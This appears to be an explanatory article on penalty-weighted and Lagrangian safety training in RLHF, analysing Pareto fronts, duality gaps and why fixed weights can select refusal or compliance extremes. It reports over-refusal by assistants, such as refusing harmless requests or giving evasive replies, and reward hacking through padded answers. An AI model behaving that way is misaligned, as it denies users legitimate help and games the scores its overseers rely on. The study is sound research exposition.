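# When penalty-weighted safety training fails to find helpful and harmless policies

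## How penalties and multipliers are used in safety training

After the first stage of its training, a large language model can continue almost any text, including harmful text. Developers then train it further to answer questions usefully and decline requests that would cause harm. Much of this later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a scoring model rates them, and an algorithm makes highly rated responses more likely. To train for both helpfulness and safety, developers commonly subtract a weighted penalty for harm from a score for helpfulness. The weight may be a constant chosen beforehand or a Lagrange multiplier, which the training algorithm raises and lowers as training proceeds.

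Either method could in principle produce a model that is neither safe nor useful, even though a better one was achievable. Whether that happens, and why, depends on where the two scores come from and how the training algorithm uses them.

### Scores learned from comparisons

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks it into three steps. Developers first teach a model to follow instructions by having it imitate examples. They then collect human judgements about pairs of responses and fit a reward model to those judgements. Finally, they train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) applied this method to GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT, and later methods built on it. Leading developers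 now run many more rounds of training, and RLHF is one component among several.

Let x be a prompt, y a response, and π(y | x) the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x. Researchers call π a policy, and "policy" below always means the language model seen in this way. In textbook reinforcement learning, an agent acts many times, and each action changes the situation it faces next. In RLHF, as Lambert explains, the prompt usually comes from a dataset rather than from earlier actions, and the whole response counts as a single action that gets one score at the end.

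To build the reward model, annotators look at two responses to the same prompt and pick the more helpful one. The Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of pairwise choice, turns those picks into numbers by assuming that

P(annotator prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores mean a 50 per cent chance of preference either way, and a lead of 2 points means about 88 per cent. Fitting the model means adjusting r until the choices that annotators actually made come out as probable as possible.

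A cost model, c(x, y), is trained by the same procedure, except that annotators pick the more harmful response, so a higher score is worse. The formula contains only the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to every score changes no prediction. This doesn't matter for a reward that training only pushes upwards, but a safety limit such as "cost at most 3" has no meaning unless the scale has a fixed zero.

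Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024) brought constrained reinforcement learning into RLHF with *Safe RLHF*. To set the zero point of their cost scores, they asked annotators to label each response as safe or unsafe, as well as to compare responses. An extra term in the cost model's training uses these labels to push the scores of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless ones below it. When they left this term out and fitted costs to comparisons alone, the scores matched the safety labels only 55.4 per cent of the time.

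### How training moves the policy

The training algorithm samples responses from the current policy, scores them, and nudges the model's parameters θ. In its simplest form the nudge is

Δθ ∝ A · ∇ log π(y | x).

The gradient on the right is the direction in parameter space that makes response y more likely. The advantage A measures how much better y scored than a baseline, often the average score of the other responses sampled for the same prompt. Suppose three responses score 1, 1 and 4. The response scoring 4 is 3 above the average of the other two, so the update makes it more likely. Each response scoring 1 is 1.5 below the average of the other two, so the update makes it less likely. The calculation includes only responses that the model generates.

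Left to itself this procedure overshoots. A learned score is a stand-in for what people want, and a policy that pursues it hard enough finds responses that score well without being any good. Lambert gives the examples of padded, confident-sounding answers and of rare word fragments that happen to trigger high scores. Developers therefore add a term that holds the policy near a reference model, usually the instruction-following model from which training began. The term uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over responses drawn from the policy, of

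log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x).

The KL divergence of the policy from the reference model is zero when the two models behave identically. It grows large when the policy often gives responses that the reference model would almost never give. Training subtracts β times this divergence from the reward, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model. According to Lambert, most RLHF systems still had such a term in 2026.

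### The constrained problem

Write R(π) for the policy's expected reward, C(π) for its expected cost, and d for the highest expected cost that the developers will accept. The problem they would like to solve is

maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d.

The KL term can sit inside R(π) without changing anything in the form of the argument. A policy that meets the limit is feasible.

Control theorists studied this kind of problem long before language models. They call it a constrained Markov decision process. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) credits the idea to Altman's 1999 work and lists its components: a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, a reward, a cost, and a distribution over starting states. When a language model answers a single prompt, the state is the prompt and the action is the response. The rule for changing states is not needed,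 because the response ends the episode.

This formulation remains in use. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls Dai and colleagues' version the "standard constrained RLHF objective" and uses it as a test case for a new algorithm.

A toy case with three policies illustrates the trade-off. The first always refuses, for a reward of 0 and a cost of 0. The second complies with everything, for a reward of 10 and a cost of 10. The third gives careful answers that help where they can and leave out the dangerous parts, for a reward of 2.5 and a cost of 3. If the cost limit is 3, only the refusing and careful policies meet it, and a developer choosing among these three would want the careful one because its reward is higher.

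### Turning two scores into one

Policy-gradient training needs a single number per response, and the constrained problem supplies two numbers and a limit. The older and simpler way out is a fixed penalty, also called linear scalarization. Developers choose a constant w ≥ 0 and train the policy to maximise

R(π) − w · C(π).

This expression does not include the limit d. Developers find the cost that a given w produces by training a model with that w and measuring the model's cost.

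The Lagrangian method keeps the limit in view. Its objective, the Lagrangian, is

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ · (C(π) − d),

and training alternates between two moves. It improves the policy for the current λ, then adjusts λ by the rule

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (C(π) − d)),

where η is a step size. If the policy costs too much, λ rises and harm weighs more heavily in the next round. If the policy has room to spare, λ falls, though never below zero, and helpfulness gets more of the say. With η = 0.1 in the toy case, a policy that complies with everything exceeds the limit by 7 and pushes λ up by 0.7. A policy that always refuses sits 3 below the limit, so λ comes down by 0.3. The careful answer sits exactly on the limit and leaves λ where it was. Researchers call this back-and-forth primal-dual training, the policy being the "primal" variable and the multiplier the "dual" one.

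Training with a fixed penalty is a special case of the Lagrangian method. For any given λ, the limit d enters the Lagrangian only through the term λ · d, which does not depend on the policy. The policy update is therefore the same as under a fixed penalty with w = λ. If the dual step size η is zero, λ keeps its starting value, so the penalty stays fixed throughout training. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) describe fixed penalization this way in *Position*.

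Ramirez and colleagues argue that the main advantage of adjusting the multiplier during training is that developers can state what they want. A cost limit is in the units of the cost score, and anyone can check whether a model meets it. A penalty weight sets how much of one score to trade for another, and its effect on the final cost is hard to predict. They give the example of a neural network that had to have at least half of its parameters set to zero. A bisection search over penalty weights took seven full training runs to get close to that target, while a constrained method can do it in one. Theirs is a position paper and the example doesn't involve language models, but the difficulty is a general one. They also concede that a penalty may be better when safety is a preference to be weighed against others, with no firm limit.

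Working systems depart from the textbook rule. Dai and colleagues update the logarithm of the multiplier:

ln λ ← ln λ + α · λ · (C(π) − d),

with α as the step size and a moving average of recent cost scores standing in for C(π). This keeps λ positive without any need for the max. It also makes the speed of adjustment depend on λ itself. For small steps the change in λ is roughly α · λ² times the violation, so a multiplier that has become small recovers slowly when costs rise again.

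They also divide the combined training signal by 1 + λ. At λ = 1, reward and cost each get half the weight, and at λ = 9, reward gets a tenth. The KL term keeps its full weight β at every λ because they subtract it from the reward and add it to the cost. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* instead caps the multiplier at a fixed maximum.

Algorithms also differ in how thoroughly they improve the policy between updates to the multiplier λ. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) uses this difference to place existing methods in one framework. Safe RLHF takes a few gradient steps between updates. Other methods train the policy almost to completion each time, which takes far more computation. Others skip the intermediate training and use a formula for the best policy, which exists only if one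 ignores that a neural network has to represent that policy.

### The Pareto front, the dual function and the duality gap

Some policies are plainly bad bargains. If another available policy is more helpful at no greater cost, or less harmful at no loss of reward, nobody has a reason to keep the original. A policy is Pareto-optimal when no such improvement exists, that is, when there is no policy π′ with

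R(π′) ≥ R(π) and C(π′) ≤ C(π), at least one of them strictly.

The Pareto front is the set of reward and cost values that these policies achieve:

{(R(π), C(π)) : π is Pareto-optimal}.

If refusing, complying and answering carefully are the only options, all three are on the front, because each option with a higher reward also has a higher cost. A rambling answer with reward 2 and cost 4 would not be on the front, because the careful answer has a higher reward and a lower cost. Being on the front is a weak requirement, since even a model that refuses everything can be Pareto-optimal.

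The remaining two definitions concern the multiplier. For each λ, suppose that training finds the policy with the highest Lagrangian. The dual function records the value it reaches:

g(λ) = max over π of L(π, λ).

Each value of g is at least as high as the reward of the best feasible policy. A feasible policy has C(π) − d at or below zero, so subtracting λ times that amount leaves its score unchanged or raises it, and the maximum score over all policies is at least as high. In the toy case with λ = 0.5, refusing scores 1.5, the careful answer 2.5 and complying 6.5, so g(0.5) = 6.5, well above the best feasible policy's reward of 2.5. At λ = 2, refusing scores highest, at 6. The multiplier method searches for the λ that minimizes this upper bound.

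The update rule is a way of carrying out that search. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, derive the slope of g for RLHF with a KL term and find that it equals d − C(π_λ), the limit minus the expected cost of the best policy for that λ. Moving λ downhill on g therefore means adding η · (C(π_λ) − d), which is the update given above. They also show that this expected cost never rises as λ rises. The best policy itself has a simple form:

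π_λ(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp((r(x, y) − λ · c(x, y)) / β).

The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that grows with reward and shrinks with cost. With a cost multiplier of λ = 1 and a KL coefficient of β = 0.5, one extra unit of cost at equal reward cuts that factor to about a seventh of its value. In economic terms, λ is a shadow price, the amount of reward gained by permitting one more unit of harm. Chittepu and colleagues use the same multiplier without further training to choose among several responses that a finished model has written.

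Finding the lowest point of g does not by itself solve the constrained problem. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, write the possible shortfall as

Δ = D* − P*,

where D* is the lowest value of g(λ) and P* is the reward of the best feasible policy. This is the duality gap. If it is zero, the bound is exact. If it is positive, no multiplier closes the distance between what the dual problem indicates and what a feasible policy can earn. The title of their paper states their theorem, which comes with conditions.

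### Why refusal matters

Helpfulness and harmlessness scores differ most visibly on refusals. Dai and colleagues illustrate this with a request for advice on becoming a serial killer. A detailed, well-organised answer ranks first for helpfulness, while a refusal ranks first for harmlessness. Any reasonable developer would choose the refusal here, but problems arise when training also teaches the model to refuse requests it should answer.

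*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that many policies early in the project gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. It explains that a sentence like "I can't answer that" is probably enough for a very good harmlessness score, and that a model only has to recognise harmful requests to use it, whereas being helpful is harder to learn. The data made the problem worse because annotators had marked the more harmful of two responses, so the model learned what to avoid but not how to reply well to a harmful request. The developers partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of ordinary helpfulness prompts.

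*Constitutional AI* (2022), a follow-up to that project, attributes the problem to annotators rewarding evasive replies to harmful inputs. It also describes the extreme case of an assistant that answers every question with "I don't know," which is harmless but useless.

The best-known public example of a model refusing a harmless request is probably the Llama 2 chat model of 2023, which declined to explain how to "kill" a Linux process. Lambert warns against attributing such refusals to the training method alone, since system prompts and the developers' data guidelines also contributed, and he notes that they have become less prominent. These cases are therefore weak evidence about penalties, although they do show that a model can score well on safety by being unhelpful.

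In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) made a more controlled measurement. They trained 54 small reward models on helpfulness comparisons, harmlessness comparisons or both. They then tested whether each reward model ranked the better of two responses higher, both on prompts an assistant should refuse and on prompts it should answer.

| Trained on | Correct where refusal is right | Correct where an answer is right |
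|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | 98.67% | 5.76% |
| Helpfulness only | 11.51% | 91.36% |
| Both | 86.08% | 63.91% |

Guessing would get about half of such pairs right, so an accuracy of 5.76 per cent means the harmlessness-only models consistently rated the wrong response above the proper answer. Mixed training recovered much of the loss but fell short of each specialist in the area that specialist was trained on. These models belong to the SmolLM2 and GPT-2 families, which are far smaller than the models developers now deploy, and larger ones may well be better at telling dangerous questions from innocent ones. But where a cost model shares this flaw, it penalizes a proper answer to an innocent question more than a refusal, and raising the penalty weight widens the difference.

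## What counts as a failure to find a safe and useful policy

A developer who complains that safety training "got stuck" could mean any of five things.

- No available policy meets both requirements. If the developer wants a reward of at least 5 at a cost of at most 3, none of the three toy policies qualifies, and longer training will not create one that does.
- A policy that meets both requirements exists, but no penalty weight gives it the highest score. The careful answer turns out to be in this position.
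- The weight is right, but training returns a different policy. This can happen when several policies tie for the highest score at that weight and only some of them meet the cost limit.
- Training halts at a poor policy, either because no small change to the parameters improves the score or because the updates have become too small to matter.
- The policy meets the stated limit, but the limit measures the wrong thing. The cost model may misjudge responses, for instance, or a low average may hide some very harmful ones.

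The remedies differ, since more training may help a run that stopped too early but won't fix a faulty cost model. Ramirez and colleagues distinguish solving the wrong problem, which results from a badly chosen penalty weight, from solving the right problem poorly, which can result from a badly chosen step size for the multiplier. They also point out that a multiplier that never stops growing often means that no policy can meet the limit. That warning will probably be rare in safety training, because refusing satisfies almost any limit on harm. The multiplier responds only to cost, so it can stabilize even when every policy within the limit is useless.

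Experiments can test whether a careful answer exists. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to choose among three kinds of reply: a direct answer, general guidance without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. To test the method, the researchers trained two models that differed only in their safety training. One learned when to refuse, and the other learned to be as helpful as the safety rules allowed. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, the second model was more helpful. It was also safer on dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and about equally safe on the rest. So the refusal-trained model had not reached the limit of what its architecture could do.

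A vague answer can still be unsafe. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on requests whose wording ranged from benign to malicious while the underlying task stayed the same. High-level answers that stayed on the risky topic were often unsafe, while answers that turned the request into a safer task and addressed that task concretely were unsafe much less often.

### Why an exact maximiser is Pareto-optimal

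An exact maximiser of the penalised score is always Pareto-optimal. To see why, let w be positive and let π* have the highest value of R(π) − w · C(π) among all available policies. Suppose that some available policy π′ dominates it, meaning that

R(π′) ≥ R(π*) and C(π′) ≤ C(π*), at least one of them strictly.

Multiplying the cost inequality by −w reverses it, and adding the result to the reward inequality gives

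R(π′) − w · C(π′) > R(π*) − w · C(π*).

But then π′ has a higher penalised score than π*, which by assumption has the highest. So no such π′ exists, and π* is Pareto-optimal.

The argument holds whatever the shape of the set of policies. *An Extension of the Non-Inferior Set Estimation Algorithm for Many Objectives* (2017) gives the same proof by contradiction for convex, non-convex and discrete sets. However, the weight must be positive. If a weight may be zero, according to *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026), the theorem guarantees only weak Pareto optimality, meaning that no policy is strictly better on both scores. With w = 0, for example, full compliance (reward 10, cost 10) ties with a reckless policy that has reward 10 and cost 12, and training could return either. The textbook multiplier rule can reduce λ to exactly zero, but the logarithmic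 update that Dai and colleagues use cannot.

The theorem also requires exact maximisation, which gradient training does not guarantee. *Gradient Based Biobjective Shape Optimization* (2019), a study of ceramic components, notes that a global optimum of a weighted sum is Pareto-optimal, but a point where the sum's gradient is zero is only guaranteed to be Pareto-stationary. No small step from such a point improves both objectives, although a distant policy may be better on both.

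If an available policy dominates the trained one, the optimisation was imperfect. A badly chosen weight cannot fully explain the result, because no positive weight makes a dominated policy optimal. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) extends this to every way of combining the scores in which improving one without worsening the other always raises the total.

When R includes the KL term, exact training can reject a policy that dominates the chosen one on raw reward and cost. Suppose two policies both have a cost of 3. The first has a raw reward of 4 and a KL penalty of 2 for diverging from the reference model, while the second has a raw reward of 3 and no penalty. Exact training picks the second because its R is 3 and the first policy's is 2. Anyone using dominance to diagnose a training run therefore has to compare the scores that the run maximised.

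People can also judge a policy to be bad when no available policy dominates it on the learned scores. In that case, the weight or the scores may be wrong. The over-cautious assistants in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* seem to result largely from faulty scores. Their harmlessness scores were in the upper tail of the comparison data, so the optimiser had done well on the measure it was given. The developers would have preferred a model that explained why a request was harmful and perhaps tried to talk the user out of it, which they nicknamed a "hostage negotiator", but the models could learn little of this from their data. Their helpfulness scores were probably also under-optimised, so faulty scores were probably not the only problem.

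Larger models may have less trouble of this kind. When the developers in the same project raised the weight on harmlessness comparisons from 1 to 10 in training the models that score responses, accuracy on helpfulness comparisons fell by 7.4 per cent in a model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5 per cent in one with 52 billion. Helpfulness scores also have faults. Tanwar and Atanasova found that reward models trained only on harmlessness did better than those trained only on helpfulness at tests that penalise superficially helpful but misleading answers.

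### Missing two thresholds and being dominated

Calling a policy "neither safe nor useful" suggests that it misses two thresholds, a minimum for reward and a maximum for cost. Whether another policy dominates it is a separate matter. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, provide real examples of the difference. They audited 21 models with publicly available parameters and measured how often each refused harmless prompts (over-refusal) and how often it produced unsafe content in response to toxic ones (harmful compliance). These are five of their results on OR-Bench, one of the test sets:

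| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Suppose a developer will accept up to 15 per cent over-refusal and 1 per cent harmful compliance. Llama-3-8B meets both thresholds, even though Qwen-2.5-7B dominates it. DeepSeek-R1-7B refuses the least, so none of the other four models dominates it, but it misses the harmful-compliance threshold by a wide margin. Airavata-7B misses both thresholds, and three of the other models dominate it.

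Of the models audited, Airavata-7B comes closest to being neither safe nor useful, but it isn't evidence that penalty training fails. The models differ in their developers, data and training methods, and a policy like Qwen's may never have been available to Airavata's developers. The harmful-compliance figures also varied considerably depending on which model Al Hasan and Biswas used as a judge. The audit does show that refusing more often doesn't guarantee safety. Across the 21 models, the correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance was −0.032, which is practically zero.

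If a policy misses both thresholds and some available policy meets both, the second has a strictly higher reward and a strictly lower cost, so it dominates the first. For example, with thresholds of 2.5 for reward and 3 for cost, the careful answer dominates the rambling one (reward 2, cost 4). Exact penalty training will therefore never return the rambling answer while the careful one is available, whatever the penalty weight. It can still return a policy that always refuses or always complies. If a trained policy misses both thresholds on average, then the optimisation was imperfect, no available policy could meet both thresholds, or training maximised something other than the scores used to judge the result.

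### Refusing 70 per cent of the time

That conclusion is about averages, which can make a policy look better than it is. A language model assigns probabilities to its responses, so it can refuse a request 70 per cent of the time and comply fully the other 30 per cent. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) shows that choosing at random between two networks gives a weighted average of their losses, and the same arithmetic applies here. The expected reward is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 = 3, and the expected cost is also 3.

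| Policy | Average reward | Average cost | What one user receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always refuse | 0 | 0 | No help |
| Always comply | 10 | 10 | Full help, with a cost of 10 |
| Careful answer | 2.5 | 3 | Some help, with a cost of 3 |
| Refuse 70%, comply 30% | 3 | 3 | Either no help or a cost of 10 |

The mixture meets the cost limit of 3 and earns more than the careful answer. On average scores, it dominates the careful answer, as does any mixture that complies between 25 and 30 per cent of the time. The careful answer is on the Pareto front only if mixtures are excluded. The 2014 survey describes the same effect with three actions that score (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) on two objectives, where higher is better on both. None of the three dominates another, but choosing between the first two by coin toss gives an average of (1.5, 1.5), which dominates the third.

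Whether the coin toss is better depends on when the averaging is done. Suppose the value of an outcome is the product of its two scores. Averaging the scores first makes the coin toss worth 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 and the balanced action worth 1. Valuing each outcome first makes the coin toss worth 0, because every outcome has a zero in it, while the balanced action is still worth 1. The survey recommends averaging first when the same person uses a policy many times and the results add up, and valuing each outcome first when each run serves someone different. In its medical example, a policy that gives some patients strong relief with severe side effects and gives others neither may look excellent on average, but each patient is likely to be unhappy with the result.

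Other work makes similar distinctions. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) rules out any policy that might open a dam's gates and flood a town, however good its other outcomes. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) makes the choice depend on how critical the policy's decisions are. Hayes and Verstraeten (2021), in *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance*, propose comparing whole distributions of outcomes instead of their averages. By that standard, the mixture no longer dominates the careful answer, because the mixture delivers a reward of at least 2.5 only 30 per cent of the time, while the careful answer always does.

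For a chatbot answering dangerous requests, it seems right to score each response before averaging. If the chatbot refuses seven people and fully helps three others, the refusals do not undo the harm. A refused user can also ask again. If each attempt independently has a 30 per cent chance of full compliance, five attempts produce at least one fully compliant answer with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent. Yuan and colleagues train on the product of a helpfulness score and a safety score for each response, and Uppaal and colleagues evaluate models with a similar product. Under such a measure, bare refusals and harmful answers both score close to zero, and so does any mixture of them.

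This distinction does not affect the penalised score R − w · C, because the score is linear. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) notes that the order of averaging makes no difference to a linear measure. At every weight, the mixture scores the same as a policy that reliably gives answers with reward 3 and cost 3.

Of the policies in the table, the mixture therefore best fits the description "neither safe nor useful", even though it looks better on average than the careful answer. Always refusing is safe but useless, and always complying is useful but unsafe. The 70/30 split is artificial, but real models can be inconsistent in a similar way. Yuan and colleagues asked o3, an earlier OpenAI model trained to refuse, for technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. The model fully answered one wording of the request and refused another that asked for the same information.

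Dai and colleagues begin with a limit that every response must meet, then replace it with a limit on the average across responses because the stricter limit is hard to guarantee. The 70/30 mixture meets the average limit, but 30 per cent of its responses would break a per-response limit of 3.

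## Why no fixed penalty weight may select the balanced policy

Suppose a developer rules out random mixtures and wants the careful answer every time. The careful answer is then Pareto-optimal, but no fixed penalty weight gives it the highest score.

To match or beat full compliance (reward 10, cost 10), the careful answer (reward 2.5, cost 3) needs

2.5 − 3w ≥ 10 − 10w, which means w ≥ 7.5/7 ≈ 1.07.

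To match or beat refusal, which scores 0 at every weight, it needs

2.5 − 3w ≥ 0, which means w ≤ 2.5/3 ≈ 0.83.

No weight meets both conditions, so a finer search won't help. Compliance scores highest at every weight below 1, and refusal scores highest at every weight above 1. At exactly 1 they tie at 0, while the careful answer scores −0.5.

The penalty weight is the amount of reward subtracted for each unit of cost, which measures harm. Moving from refusal to the careful answer gains 2.5 points of reward and adds 3 units of cost, or 0.83 points per unit. Moving on to full compliance gains another 7.5 points and adds 7 more units, or 1.07 points per unit. Any weight low enough to justify the first step also justifies the second, so no fixed weight makes the careful answer the best choice.

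### The straight-line test

The same argument can be shown on a graph, with each policy's cost on the horizontal axis and its reward on the vertical axis. Policies with the same penalised score lie on a straight line with slope w. A higher score moves this line up without changing its slope, so the policy with the highest score is the last one the line touches as it moves up.

A fixed penalty weight can't select a policy that sits in a dent in the boundary of the available policies. On a plot of reward against cost, the straight line from refusal to compliance passes through a reward of 3 at a cost of 3. The careful answer has the same cost but a reward of only 2.5, which puts it below the line, so either refusal or compliance scores higher at every penalty weight.

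The dent is only half a point deep. If the careful answer had a reward of 3.5, it would win at any weight between 0.93 and 1.17. The dent also depends on how the cost model spaces its scores. Squaring the three costs gives 0, 9 and 100, which keeps the policies in the same order, but the careful answer with its original reward now wins at any weight between 0.08 and 0.28. So a dent may come from the scale of the scores as much as from the policies themselves.

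When each extra unit of cost adds less reward than the one before, the front has no dent, and a fixed weight can select the balanced policy. Ramirez and colleagues prove a version of this for convex problems. If a solution of the constrained problem has a Lagrange multiplier, that solution is also optimal for the penalised problem with the multiplier as the fixed weight.

### A smooth curve on which every weight picks an extreme

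One might blame the three-policy example on the lack of options between the careful answer and full compliance. Ramirez and colleagues give an example with a continuous range of options and the same failure:

minimise cos x subject to sin x ≤ ε, for x between 0 and π/2,

where ε is a limit between 0 and 1. Think of x as how far a policy has moved from refusing everything (x = 0) to complying with everything (x = π/2). Then sin x is the harm, which rises from 0 to 1, and cos x is the lost helpfulness, which falls from 1 to 0. The best choice is the largest x that the limit allows, x* = arcsin ε. For ε = 0.5 this is about 0.52, and the lost helpfulness there is 0.87.

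With a fixed weight c, training would instead minimise

P(x) = cos x + c · sin x.

The second derivative of P is −cos x − c · sin x, which is negative between the endpoints, so P is concave and lowest at an endpoint. The endpoint values are P(0) = 1 and P(π/2) = c. If c is below 1, the minimum is full compliance, which breaks the limit. If c is above 1, the minimum is full refusal. If c equals 1, the two endpoints tie. No weight selects any point in between, even though all of those points are Pareto-optimal.

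Knowing the correct multiplier doesn't help either. For ε = 0.5 it is about 0.58, and with that weight the slope of P at x* is zero, as the theory of multipliers requires. But P peaks at x*, where it equals 1.15, compared with 1 at full refusal and 0.58 at full compliance, so the policy the developer wants has the worst penalised score.

Ramirez and colleagues adapted the example from Degrave and Korshunova's blog post *Why are machine learning algorithms hard to tune?* (2021), which argues that many machine-learning problems have several objectives and that adding them up makes the algorithms hard to tune. In a second post, Degrave and Korshunova recommend settings that are meaningful in themselves, so that a developer can specify the desired result directly.

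### Stating the limit explicitly

A cost limit is such a setting. Ramirez and colleagues point out that the constrained problem can reach every Pareto-optimal trade-off, including those that a weighted sum misses. But when they used the textbook multiplier update to solve the constrained problem in the cosine example, x either oscillated around the solution or got stuck at an endpoint.

They then damped the update by making the multiplier respond to the current violation as well as to the accumulated total. With strong enough damping, the method found the correct x at all eight limits they tried, from 0.1 to 0.8. They explain that damping of this kind is equivalent to the augmented Lagrangian method, which adds a squared penalty for missing the limit:

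(ρ/2) · (sin x − ε)².

This term is zero at x* and grows on both sides of it. For ε = 0.5, any ρ above about 1.54 turns the top of the arch into a local minimum, where gradient descent can converge.

A simpler remedy is to penalise only the cost above the limit and maximise R − w · max(0, C − d). In the three-policy example with d = 3, refusal scores 0, the careful answer 2.5 and compliance 10 − 7w. The careful answer scores highest at every weight above 1.07, so the developer no longer needs to find an exact weight. Ramirez and colleagues explicitly exempt penalties on violations from their criticism.

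Failing to hit a target with fixed weights does not prove that a dent exists. In another experiment, Ramirez and colleagues trained a small classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70 per cent. They tried 20 penalty weights. The 14 smallest left the average between 50 and 54 per cent, and the six largest raised it to 75 per cent or more. When they instead used the same 20 values as step sizes for an adjustable multiplier, 15 reached the target. But they concede that a finer search might well find a suitable fixed weight between 1 and 2.15, whereas in the cosine example no such weight exists.

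### Dents in networks with too little shared capacity

Hu and colleagues work out when dents appear in a simple case, two-layer linear networks trained on several regression tasks at once. The first layer compresses each input into q numbers shared by all the tasks, and the second layer predicts each task's output as a separate weighted sum of those numbers. If q is at least the number of tasks, the network can make the best linear prediction for every task simultaneously. If q is smaller, improving the predictions for one task can worsen those for another.

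The analysis is clearest for q = 1. Let the vector ŷᵢ hold the best linear predictions for task i. The network in effect chooses one direction s, a vector of length 1, and captures

⟨ŷᵢ, s⟩²

of task i, where the angle brackets denote the inner product. Before squaring, the attainable inner products form the surface of an ellipsoid. Squaring removes their signs and folds the ellipsoid into several overlapping surfaces, 2^(k−1) of them for k tasks. Three tasks give four surfaces, and a result that serves all three tasks equally can lie where surfaces meet, at the bottom of a valley.

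For example, suppose the three vectors ŷᵢ have length 1 and point slightly away from one another, with an inner product of −0.2 for each pair. The network can capture 0.36 of every task, for a total of 1.08, and it cannot improve any task from there without harming another. It can also capture 0.6 of two tasks and none of the third, for a total of 1.2. With equal weights, training selects the second result because its total is higher. Unequal weights can't select the balanced result either. The tasks are interchangeable, so if some set of unequal weights selected it, every reordering of those weights would too, and so would their average, which is the equal weights already ruled out.

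In a three-task problem, the weights define a plane that must touch the set of attainable results from outside. At a point where surfaces meet, the plane would have to be tangent to all of them, which is impossible if they slope differently. Hu and colleagues call this "gradient disagreement". It concerns the shape of the attainable set, unlike gradient conflict, which concerns the directions of training updates.

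For q = 1, Hu and colleagues prove that fixed weights can reach the whole front if one can reverse the signs of some of the vectors ŷᵢ so that no pair has a negative inner product. Under mild technical assumptions, this condition is also necessary. The small case fails it because at least one pair has a negative inner product whichever signs one reverses. If the vectors are drawn at random from a symmetric distribution, the chance of meeting the condition shrinks very quickly as the number of tasks grows. Hu and colleagues prove a similar result for q one less than the number of tasks, but do not settle the widths in between.

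With only two tasks, however, the condition always holds, because reversing one vector turns a negative inner product positive. Two objectives therefore never produce a dent in this class of networks. Safety training with one reward and one cost has two objectives, so the theorem is weak evidence that such training has the problem. There is more reason to suspect the problem when developers add separate penalties for several kinds of harm.

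Hu and colleagues also tested the prediction on a robotics dataset, with three of its torque measurements as the tasks and q = 1. They trained 100,000 models with random task weights. The results clustered near the corners and edges of the front, where a model does well on one or two tasks, and left much of the centre empty. Two algorithms that search for updates that improve every task found balanced solutions in the centre. However, Hu and colleagues acknowledge that in several empirical comparisons on modern networks, well-tuned fixed weights did as well as such algorithms or better, and that the theory does not yet explain why.

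### What a larger model changes

A wide enough network removes the problem in the setting that Hu and colleagues study. They prove that a network with a standard nonlinearity can fit every training label for every task if it has as many hidden units as the number of training examples multiplied by the number of tasks. All the losses can then be zero at once, so the Pareto front shrinks to a single point, and any set of positive weights selects it.

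The proof that large networks can escape dents does not cover safety training of language models, however large, because it depends on each task having its own output. A network with enough capacity can predict one torque perfectly without spoiling its prediction of another. In safety training, the reward model and the cost model score the same response. If a user asks for working instructions for a weapon, a larger model does not make the instructions less harmful or a refusal more informative. Extra capacity can help the model tell dangerous requests from innocent ones and write careful answers that a small model could not. That may raise the careful answer out of the dent, but no theorem guarantees it.

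Other theory is more favourable to fixed weights. In *SURF*, Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026) study policies that can assign any probabilities to their actions and that incur a KL penalty for departing from a reference model. When the objectives include that penalty, each point on the front can be reached with some fixed weight. The guarantee assumes that the policy is a complete table of probabilities, which a neural network only approximates.

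The three-policy example shows that the guarantee can hold without producing a model that answers carefully. Suppose the reference model gives each response a probability of one third, and the KL coefficient β is 0.1. As the penalty weight rises from 0.95 to 1.05, the expected cost of the best policy falls from 9.9 to 0.07. A weight of about 1.008 gives an expected cost of 3, but the resulting policy is almost exactly the random mixture that refuses 70 per cent of the time and otherwise gives the high-cost answer. The probability of the careful answer stays below 0.4 per cent at every weight.

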